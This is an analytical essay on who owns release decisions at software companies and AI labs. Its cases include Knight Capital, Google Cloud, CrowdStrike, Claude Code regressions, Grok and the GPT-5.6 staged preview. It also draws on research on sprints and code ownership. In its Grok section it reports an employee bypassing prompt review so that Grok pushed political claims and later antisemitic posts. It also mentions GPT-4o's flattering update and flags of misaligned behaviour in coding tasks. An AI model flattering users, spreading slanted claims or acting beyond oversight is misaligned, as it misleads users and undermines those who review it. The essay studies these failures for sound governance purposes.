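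Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues write that the loss bankrupted Knight, but the firm survived and combined with another trading company, GETCO, in July 2013. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. That is probably right, though such a check would only have been the last of several chances to catch the fault. Someone could also have deleted Power Peg in 2003, tested it in 2005 or chosen a new flag in 2012. Each would have been a small technical choice, and anyone making it was unlikely to think of it as a decision about hundreds of millions of dollars.

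### Google Cloud and the missing flag

An outage on June 12, 2025 disrupted Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the many businesses that depend on them. Google took the outage as a reason to use flags, whereas Knight's loss might suggest avoiding them. Ventrata, one of the affected businesses, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On May 29, Google added a feature to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Engineers installed the new code one region at a time to limit the harm from any fault. But the faulty part of the code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the installation. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed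 in every region.

Google's engineers identified the cause of the outage within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had used a "red button" to turn off the faulty part everywhere, although the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google faulted the code for not handling the error properly and for having no feature flag. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that with a flag, "the issue would have been caught in staging". Google promised to put every change to critical software behind a flag that is off by default.

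Google's claim is plausible but depends on timing. If the flag had still been off when the blank policy arrived, nothing would have crashed, and engineers would have found the fault when they turned the feature on for Google's own projects. If they had turned it on everywhere in the first week of June, before any such policy existed, the feature would have looked safe and the outage would have happened anyway. A flag lets someone stop between steps, but that person still has to test the feature under the conditions it will meet.

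The trigger also came from outside the code. Google installed software carefully but took much less care when distributing the policy data that the software read. AI labs could easily have the same imbalance, with a demanding process for new models and a lighter one for the models' prompts and settings.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of such changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was getting worse. Anthropic attributed the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline.

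| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Faulty clearing of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on answer length in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

This was a failure of quality, and Anthropic did not report that Claude had become more dangerous. The episode is evidence only about process, but similar changes could affect safety. For example, an instruction to keep answers short might lead a medical chatbot to leave out a warning, and the instruction would pass through much the same checks.

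Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because, at high effort, Claude sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and made the setting easier to find when users complained, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it. Someone seems to have owned this decision and chosen badly, but Anthropic writes "we" throughout and doesn't say who.

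The second change was meant to make returning to an old session faster and cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had chosen its course of action, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

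The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which check the whole program), automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and most tests don't use idle sessions. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One was running only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff were therefore testing a different combination of changes from the one customers had, and they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

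Anthropic's account suggests that the original reviewers may have seen too little of the surrounding code to judge the change, rather than relied on one another to catch the bug. The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code's handling of conversations, the programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it was also given the code of the related systems, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. If missing code was the problem, adding more reviewers who saw the same code would not have helped.

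Because Opus 4.7 was wordy, Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations they had chosen. During the investigation, they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes". Anthropic released the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed a decline could reasonably have blamed the new model.

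The timing of the changes explains much of the confusion. The lower effort default and the clearing bug were both active for 12 days, but users who had chosen high effort would have seen only the bug, and users who never left a session idle would have seen only the lower effort. None of the changes was active from April 10 to April 16, so Claude could have seemed to recover and then get worse again. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline and was at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. It said that users made the diagnosis possible by sending specific, reproducible examples.

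Some of those users wanted to know about changes sooner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who thought it deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one. Another commenter pointed out that a person using Claude interactively can notice and correct a drop in quality, but in an automated process the damage may not show until several tasks later. Outsiders can't object to a change they don't know about, which matters more for safety than for code quality.

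Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model, and more staff would use the public version of Claude Code. For any change that might reduce intelligence, Anthropic would add a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.

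These controls address the causes well, especially the rule that covers every prompt change, because no one has to decide that an edit is important before it is tested. The additional precautions depend on someone recognising that a change might reduce intelligence, and Anthropic did not mention a matching rule for changes that might reduce safety. It also did not say who must approve a prompt change or who may refuse one, and better tests do not assign that responsibility, though they would give more information to anyone who held it.

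### Grok's prompt edits

In the early 2025 failures at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, one person could change what the chatbot told the public without effective review. Anthropic's changes, by contrast, went through many checks that missed the problem.

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, and that xAI had reversed it once people pointed it out. He blamed the employee's unfamiliarity with the company's culture, but when a company relies on culture to protect its prompt, the decision is left to anyone who has permission to edit the file.

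On May 14, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but did not publicly identify them.

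By xAI's account, someone was responsible for reviewing prompt changes, but an employee bypassed the review. However, a reviewer has no real power to reject changes if one employee can alter a live prompt in the middle of the night. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks that prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The added checks are the most important because they could technically block unreviewed changes, rather than relying on employees to follow the process.

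The remedies were tested within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X on July 8, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On July 12, xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had unintentionally added old, discarded instructions to the prompt. Among other things, they told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code and said it had restructured the system.

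If that explanation is right, the failure resembles Knight Capital's more than the May incident. Unused material had stayed in the system, and an update meant to do something else brought it back. A rule against employees editing the prompt without review would not necessarily prevent this, because the text reached the model through a code change.

The other two remedies had mixed results. Publishing the prompt let outsiders see that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it removed the line on July 8. This helped people hold the company to account, but it did not stop the posts, and a published file may not include text that other code adds later. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, hours after the update went live late on July 7, which is slow for a round-the-clock monitoring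 team, if that team was in place by then.

No later public incident clearly involves an employee getting around the review of Grok's prompt, so that control may have held. The larger scandal of the following winter came from image editing, a feature xAI offered on purpose. From late December 2025, people on X used Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of real women and children. xAI kept the feature available to everyone for about two weeks while complaints built up. It then restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January announced measures to stop Grok editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Locking or publishing the prompt would not have changed the decision to keep image editing available.

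## Staged rollouts and live tests

If xAI had first offered Grok's image editing to 1% of users, it could have withdrawn the feature before the other 99% had it. This is a good reason to stage a rollout, but staging also spreads one release decision over several days and several people, which can make it harder to tell who owns the decision.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases models of gradually increasing ability, studies how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could practise for the moment only by treating early systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first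 withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019. The company now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It argues that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

OpenAI also argues from experience. After it began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, it found that it learned far more about misuse from real use than it could have from research alone, and that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that its tests had missed, so the company paused access and restored it after adding tests and safeguards. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.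 But it is hard to dispute that real use reveals problems that testing misses, because testers can only test for problems they have thought of.

The blog post *Staged release* is more sceptical, partly because the term has become vague. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, so each stage was a stronger model. Now that most people use models on the developer's own servers, a stage may instead mean fewer users or fewer functions. The post doubts that a small advance needs staging, or that staging adds much at a lab with good testing, safeguards and monitoring. It concedes that no lab seemed to be doing all three very well, and that staging would matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so small advances may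 now carry that risk.

Small steps can also make ownership clearer. Someone who approves a single change has a fair chance of understanding it, and if something goes wrong afterwards, they know what to withdraw. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, so the people who released it had to work out which ones were at fault.

### DORA's research on small batches and outside approval

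The largest body of evidence for small steps comes from ordinary software. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google, has surveyed software professionals since 2014. It asks how often their teams release changes, how long each change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure that needs a rollback or urgent fix, and how long the service takes to recover.

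*Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who led the DORA research programme, found that teams that released software faster also tended to have more stable releases. The book draws on more than 23,000 survey responses and recommends working in small batches, which are easier to test and undo. In DORA's 2019 survey of about 1,000 people, the best-performing group released changes 208 times as often as the worst and had about a seventh of its failure rate. The pattern was less consistent in the 2024 survey of about 3,000 people. The fastest group reported that 5% of its changes failed, compared with 40% for the slowest, but the second-fastest group had a higher failure rate (20%) than the third-fastest (10%).

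DORA also studied approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board. In 2019, respondents whose organisations required this for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change as the team writes it, with automated tests to catch what they miss. These findings are a serious objection to sending every update to a central safety committee. A committee that sees a long list of changes once a week may approve changes it cannot judge, as Romanchuk and Bondar warn.

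The findings are correlations in what people reported about their own workplaces. A company may set up an approval board because it has had several bad outages, and the board and the outages will then appear together in the survey data.

DORA's larger limitation is that it measures outages and recovery, not harm to users. A medical chatbot that recommends wrong doses would count as a successful release if it didn't crash. The flattering GPT-4o update would count as a failed change because OpenAI rolled it back, but the March version that OpenAI restored would count as a success, even though users had also found it too flattering.

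### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its Falcon program on Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on, and the insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of US Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root cause analysis that August. The update was a file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. It relied on 21 pieces of input, but Falcon's code supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows. An automated checker should have rejected the file but had a bug. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st input.

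CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon's code carefully, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent files like this one to everyone at once to respond quickly to new attacks. That was defensible, since delaying a security update leaves customers exposed for longer. But the crashes were immediate and obvious, so sending the file to a few thousand computers first would almost certainly have revealed them. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files. It did not identify in its analysis who had decided that they did not need staging.

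CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had already crashed could not download the fix, and people had to repair them by hand.

### How staging changes the question

Before an ordinary launch, someone has to decide whether to release the product, but a staged rollout that has already begun often continues unless someone raises a reason to stop.

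Suppose a lab gives a new version of its medical chatbot to 1% of users on Monday, 10% on Tuesday, 50% on Wednesday and everyone on Thursday. Software widens the release automatically unless technical errors or thumbs-down ratings pass a set limit. Neither does, because people who get a wrong dose from a fluent, friendly chatbot usually don't know it is wrong. The engineer on duty on Thursday sees no alarm, so every user gets the new version even though nobody has made a decision since Monday, when a manager approved the first stage as a cautious trial.

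Someone has to set at least four things for each stage, and each can lack an owner in its own way.

| Setting | The choice | How it can lack an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | How many people get the change, and which people | The rollout tool has standard percentages, and nobody reconsiders them for a riskier change |
| Duration | How long to wait before widening | The launch date fixes the schedule, whether or not slow harms have had time to appear |
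| Stop rule | Which results halt the rollout | The product team chooses the measures and assumes that the safety team has its own |
| Person on call | Who watches the results and may halt the rollout | The engineer on duty can halt it but sees only technical faults |

These gaps are inferences from how such systems work, since labs rarely publish the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026), a typical announcement, describes the model as "rolling out" on several paid plans and explains what customers can do "as it reaches your account", but gives no stages or conditions for stopping. API developers had access from the day of the announcement, so the rollout was gradual for only some customers.

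People can also let a favourable number decide for them whether to continue a rollout, as happened with the A/B results for GPT-4o. If the lab has no measure of harm, a good result can look like a reason to continue even though it provides no evidence about safety.

Automatic rules have advantages. Software can halt a rollout at any hour, regardless of the launch date. A person who sets a limit before the release is probably under less pressure than one who must decide during it whether a bad result justifies stopping. Whoever sets the limit can own the outcome, as long as the lab records who that is and they know they will have to answer for it.

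A lab could instead pause after each stage until a particular person approved going on. This would again raise the question of who owns the decision, and DORA's results suggest that it could slow releases without making them more reliable, especially if that person approves dozens of changes a week. Manual approval makes most sense for changes whose possible harms the automatic rules can't measure.

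### How many conversations it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, for example because the chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves. If conversations are independent, a stage of *n* conversations has a (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ chance of containing no such case. For 50,000 conversations, this is about 61%. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the lab needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/100,000) conversations, or about 300,000.

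If *n* conversations contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence. After 50,000 conversations without a case, the rate could therefore be as high as about 6 in 100,000, six times the rate assumed here.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour. A test that large is well suited to comparing faults that turn up fairly often, but a fault that occurred once in 100,000 tasks would have had a 58% chance of not appearing.

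Someone also has to notice the case. The user may not complain, or may rate the conversation highly. If the medical chatbot has 5 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, and the lab recognises one in ten of those, it would find about five of the 50 serious cases each day.

| Day | Share of users | Conversations | Expected serious cases | Chance of no case | Chance of recognising none |
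|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1% | 50,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |
| Tuesday | 10% | 500,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| Wednesday | 50% | 2,500,000 | 25 | Under 0.1% | 8% |
| Thursday | 100% | 5,000,000 | 50 | Under 0.1% | 0.7% |

By Wednesday night, about 30 conversations will have gone seriously wrong, and there is still about a 5% chance that the lab has recognised none of them. The lab probably won't have recognised any on Monday or Tuesday, when stopping would do the most good.

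One recognised case may not show that the new version made such cases more common, because the old version may have produced them too. If the old rate was 1 in 100,000 conversations and the new version doubles it, an A/B test needs about 2.4 million conversations in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That assumes the lab recognises every case. If it recognises one in ten, it needs about 24 million in each group.

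These figures also hold only if early users resemble everyone else. Business customers and enthusiastic volunteers may include fewer lonely teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. Some harms also take longer to develop than any stage lasts. For example, a three-day trial will not detect a user's dependence on a chatbot if it develops over two months.

A lab can test for rare cases before release by writing conversations about self-harm and running thousands of them. It can also use automated monitoring to recognise more of the cases that occur. Both make staging more informative. By itself, staging works best against failures like CrowdStrike's, which are obvious and affect many of those who receive the change.

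A rollback can restore the old chatbot the same day, but it can't reverse an overdose or take back a working attack that a criminal has already learned. For harms like these, staging only limits how many people are exposed before the lab discovers the problem. Whoever chooses the size of the first stage therefore decides how many people bear that risk.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the US government became involved in choosing who would be in the first stage of GPT-5.6's release. Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology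 policy. Altman also discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Feedback could mean anything from a comment to a veto, and who owned the decision about each customer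 depends on which it was.

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in phases. The first was that the government had requested it. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process as a long-term default. The second was its own uncertainty about how people might use the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI wrote that it chose a phased release partly because benchmarks could not capture every possible use. It is therefore unclear how far the phased release was OpenAI's own decision.

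The legal basis was also unsettled. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. But earlier in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, which led Anthropic to take them offline. OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, though it had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models.

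The arrangement lasted less than two weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly that Thursday. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", and Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department had cleared the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

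An outside approver can clarify ownership. During the preview, someone apparently had to approve each customer, so the release couldn't widen just because nobody objected. The approver also had no revenue at stake and, unlike many of the change boards in DORA's surveys, had specialists who tested the product. If the government had published its criteria and accepted responsibility for the customer list, OpenAI could have owned the model and its safeguards, and the government could have owned the decision about who got access first.

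In practice the arrangement seems to have divided ownership of the decision between OpenAI and the government. If a customer had used GPT-5.6 for a serious attack after the public launch, OpenAI could have pointed to the government's testing, while the White House had already said that the decision was entirely OpenAI's. That account is hard to reconcile with what Altman told his staff. The Preparedness Framework gives the decision to OpenAI's leadership and makes no provision for a government veto. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that companies had no way to appeal.

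The government was also concerned mainly with cybersecurity. OpenAI ran the preview through the API and Codex, its coding product, and kept the models out of ChatGPT until the preview ended. It opened them to ChatGPT users on July 9, and Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported that access might take 24 hours to reach everyone. OpenAI could have learned little from the preview about how the models would talk to a distressed teenager, whatever it learned about hacking. Publicity about government testing might still have led people to think that someone had checked how the models would handle such conversations.

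*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that holding back a public release has its own risks, using GPT-5.6 as an example. A lab's staff can keep using an unreleased model, including to build its successor. The gap between what exists and what the public has seen then grows, and outsiders have less time to understand and respond. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that early release could speed up AI research elsewhere. It makes a good case that internal use should count as the first stage of a rollout and have its own owner, since an approver who controls only the list of outside customers has no say over that stage.

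The administration has since made the process more formal but not much more transparent. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the new framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. Two days later it reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, so that decision has an identifiable owner, but the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained secret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it again began with selected organisations and promised access to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). With the framework unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether the government or OpenAI had the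 final say on when paying users would get access.

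## Dividing safety work between teams and sprints

At most software companies, several teams build different changes at once, many of them in sprints of one to four weeks. AI labs publish almost nothing about how they plan such work, so the effects of sprints on safety at a lab must be inferred from research on other software companies and, more recently, on teams of AI agents.

### How a sprint turns an aim into tasks

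In Scrum, the best-known way of working in sprints, a "product owner" keeps a ranked list of everything the product might need, called the backlog. At the start of a sprint, the team takes items from the top of the list and splits them into pieces small enough to finish, and someone takes on each piece. A piece counts as finished when it meets a checklist the team agreed on beforehand. This makes it clear who owns each task. But the product owner mainly decides what to build first, and may have no safety information and no power to stop a release.

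Suppose the lab with the medical chatbot wants it to be more helpful to people with long-term illnesses, and four teams divide the work. One lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations, another makes its tone warmer, a third adds evening reminders that invite users back, and a fourth shortens its answers. Each team finishes in two weeks and passes its tests. The chatbot now remembers that a user felt hopeless last week, raises it late at night, agrees warmly that things sound hopeless, and leaves out the crisis line to keep the answer short. Together, the changes encourage self-harm, which no team intended or was assigned to prevent.

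Keeping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm would fit badly on any of the four teams' task lists, because a sprint task ends, while the chatbot has to stay safe after every later change. After a team finishes writing 500 test conversations about self-harm, it moves on, and someone else has to run them on the combined product and decide whether the results are good enough. The lab could add a self-harm test to every team's checklist, but each team would probably run it with the other three teams' old work, because the new work isn't ready yet. All four tests could therefore pass in the same sprint that produces a harmful combination.

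OpenAI's work on sycophancy before April 2025 may be a real example of divided safety work. The projects on sycophancy tests and emotional reliance could each have had a clear owner even if nobody was responsible for connecting them to the launch.

### How safety-critical industries adapted

Companies that make software for trains, medical devices and industrial controls faced this problem earlier. Sprints are part of "agile" methods, which use short cycles and frequent changes of plan. Safety standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, require a company to analyse the hazards of the whole system, plan how to control them, and keep evidence that the controls work.

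*SafeScrum* (Hanssen, Stålhane and Myklebust, 2018) describes one way to divide safety work. The hazard analysis and the final validation of the whole system stay outside the sprints. Within the sprints, the team keeps safety requirements on a separate backlog and links each one to the ordinary functions that could affect it. Anyone who changes a function can then see which safety requirements to check again.

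At the chatbot lab, the self-harm requirement would stay on the safety list permanently, linked to the changes in memory, tone, reminders and answer length. But this works only if someone has already realised that an evening reminder could affect a suicidal user. The hazards of a chatbot are probably harder to list than those of a railway signal.

*Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* (Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, 2013) is a case study of QUMAS, an Irish company that sold compliance software to regulated industries. Its quality assurance staff checked compliance at the end of each sprint instead of at the end of the project, and its tools linked each requirement to the relevant code and tests. The study covers only one company, and it concerns compliance with rules rather than harm to users. It is good evidence that a team can keep the records regulators want while working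 in sprints, but much weaker evidence that doing so makes a product safer.

### Product managers who trusted other teams

Someone still has to notice when a safety requirement is missing from every list. At many companies, the product manager is the natural person to do this, because they coordinate engineers and designers and set their priorities. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) examined how product managers see their responsibility for generative AI. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in the tech industry, and surveyed 303 people in product roles, just over half of them American.

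Some interviewees, usually at larger, more specialised organisations, had done little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One described the many teams and the bureaucracy a product passes through before it reaches the market, and said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

That trust is reasonable if another team is actually responsible. But engineers and designers in earlier research said that product managers decide ethical questions, while the product managers in these interviews tended to look to senior management. If senior managers expect product managers to raise anything serious, each group can wait for another, much as the students did in the bystander experiments.

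Smith and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 held this belief, and their survey gives it little direct support. Respondents chose from a list of challenges that had no option about other teams handling the matter. 17% chose the closest option, a lack of clarity about expectations or relevance to their role, while 77% chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. Uncertainty about what to do may therefore be a more common problem than uncertainty about whose job it is.

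Incentives were another obstacle. One interviewee said promotions were closely tied to shipping products, so telling people to stop without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster. A product manager whose promotion depended on shipping might know they were responsible for raising a safety problem and still keep quiet.

The survey also links company policy to safety work. Only 14% of respondents had done adversarial testing or red teaming. The odds of having done it were about 14 times as high for respondents whose workplace had a generative AI policy, after adjustment for company size and industry. The abstract describes this as "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean about 42% of people with one did, or about 8.5 times as many. The policy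 may not be the cause, since a company that cares about safety is likely to both write a policy and test its products.

All these answers are self-reports. A large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation among its staff and partners, and Google funded the research. The study counted ordinary chatbot use at work as using generative AI, so some respondents may never have released an AI product. The study makes it plausible that product managers at a frontier lab assume the safety team is taking care of safety, but it does not measure how many do.

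### Responsibility at the edge of a module

Engineers can assume that safety is the job of whoever works on the product next. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. The interviewees often acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their immediate team.

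Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that an engineer can use without understanding how each one works. Large programs would be very hard to build any other way. But an engineer who has learned to ignore everything outside a module may also ignore the people the finished product affects.

One engineer had built a machine translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had written it, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another engineer had no time in his working week for responsible AI, and no one above him had told him to worry about it.

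Even where a company had assigned the work, it did not always choose the person best placed to do it. Engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although it was a user experience researcher who talked to customers. Other teams gave the forms to contractors. One interviewee learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished staff could have been involved. The executives had the authority to decide, but they may have lacked information the team could have given them.

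Some teams looked beyond their own module. One built software that detected faces in pictures, and removed parts that would have made it easy to adapt for facial recognition, which identifies the person. Another disliked a project to track garment workers and kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew. The delay probably prevented some harm, but nobody had to state an objection or answer for the decision.

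The interviews show how people explain the limits of their jobs, but they don't measure how common such explanations are or how much harm results. Most of the boundaries were also between organisations. A lab that both trains a model and runs the chatbot built on it has an advantage, because its managers can make someone responsible for work that falls between two teams without negotiating a contract.

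The literature review *Responsible AI Practices*, by Ruster, also lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible AI. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and treats accountability as impossible when responsibility is shared across roles, teams and levels. That seems too strong. Widder and Nafus suggest that someone with authority beyond a single module, probably a manager, could decide who completes each part of a model's documentation. The same person could decide who tests the four chatbot changes together.

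### Code ownership and software faults

*Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) uses records of Windows Vista and Windows 7 to study whether software is worse when nobody clearly owns it, which interviews cannot establish. Windows consists of thousands of program files called binaries. For each binary, the researchers counted the changes each engineer had made. An engineer who made less than 5% of the changes was a minor contributor, and one who made more was a major contributor. The binary's "ownership" was the share of changes made by its most active contributor.

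Suppose a binary has had 200 changes. One engineer made 120, another made 50, and 15 others made two each. Its ownership is 60%, and it has two major contributors and 15 minor ones.

Binaries with more minor contributors had more faults before release and more failures after it, while those with higher ownership had fewer of both. Bird and colleagues suspected that when many people each contribute a little and nobody is the clear point of contact, communication breaks down and the parts stop fitting together.

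Later studies gave mixed results. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, found only a weak relationship between ownership and code quality across seven projects. *Governing the Commons* (2024) reports that a follow-up by the same group found that ownership mattered less than a module's size, its number of recent changes and its number of developers. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), a study of the software company Brightsquid, found that high ownership went with better code, but that the number of minor contributors had little to do with the number of bugs. *Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that studies disagree partly because some count changes and others count lines of code.

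*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) is the most detailed replication, comes from Microsoft itself, and covers Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. The researchers studied individual source files and their directories, and raised the threshold for a major contributor to 50% because a file has far fewer contributors than a binary. Files without a strong owner had on average six times as many bugs as files with one. The researchers then built a model that used only ownership measures to identify directories with at least one bug. Typically, about three quarters of the directories it flagged had a bug, and it found 60% of all directories with bugs. A model based only on the number of changes did much worse, so ownership was not just a proxy for how often people edited the code.

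Greiler and colleagues also counted how many parts of the company had worked on each file. The number of small teams involved had a correlation with bugs of 0.12 to 0.31, depending on the product, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the number of minor contributors, the range was 0.26 to 0.50. This is some evidence that crossing a team boundary is less of a problem than having many people who each know a little about a file.

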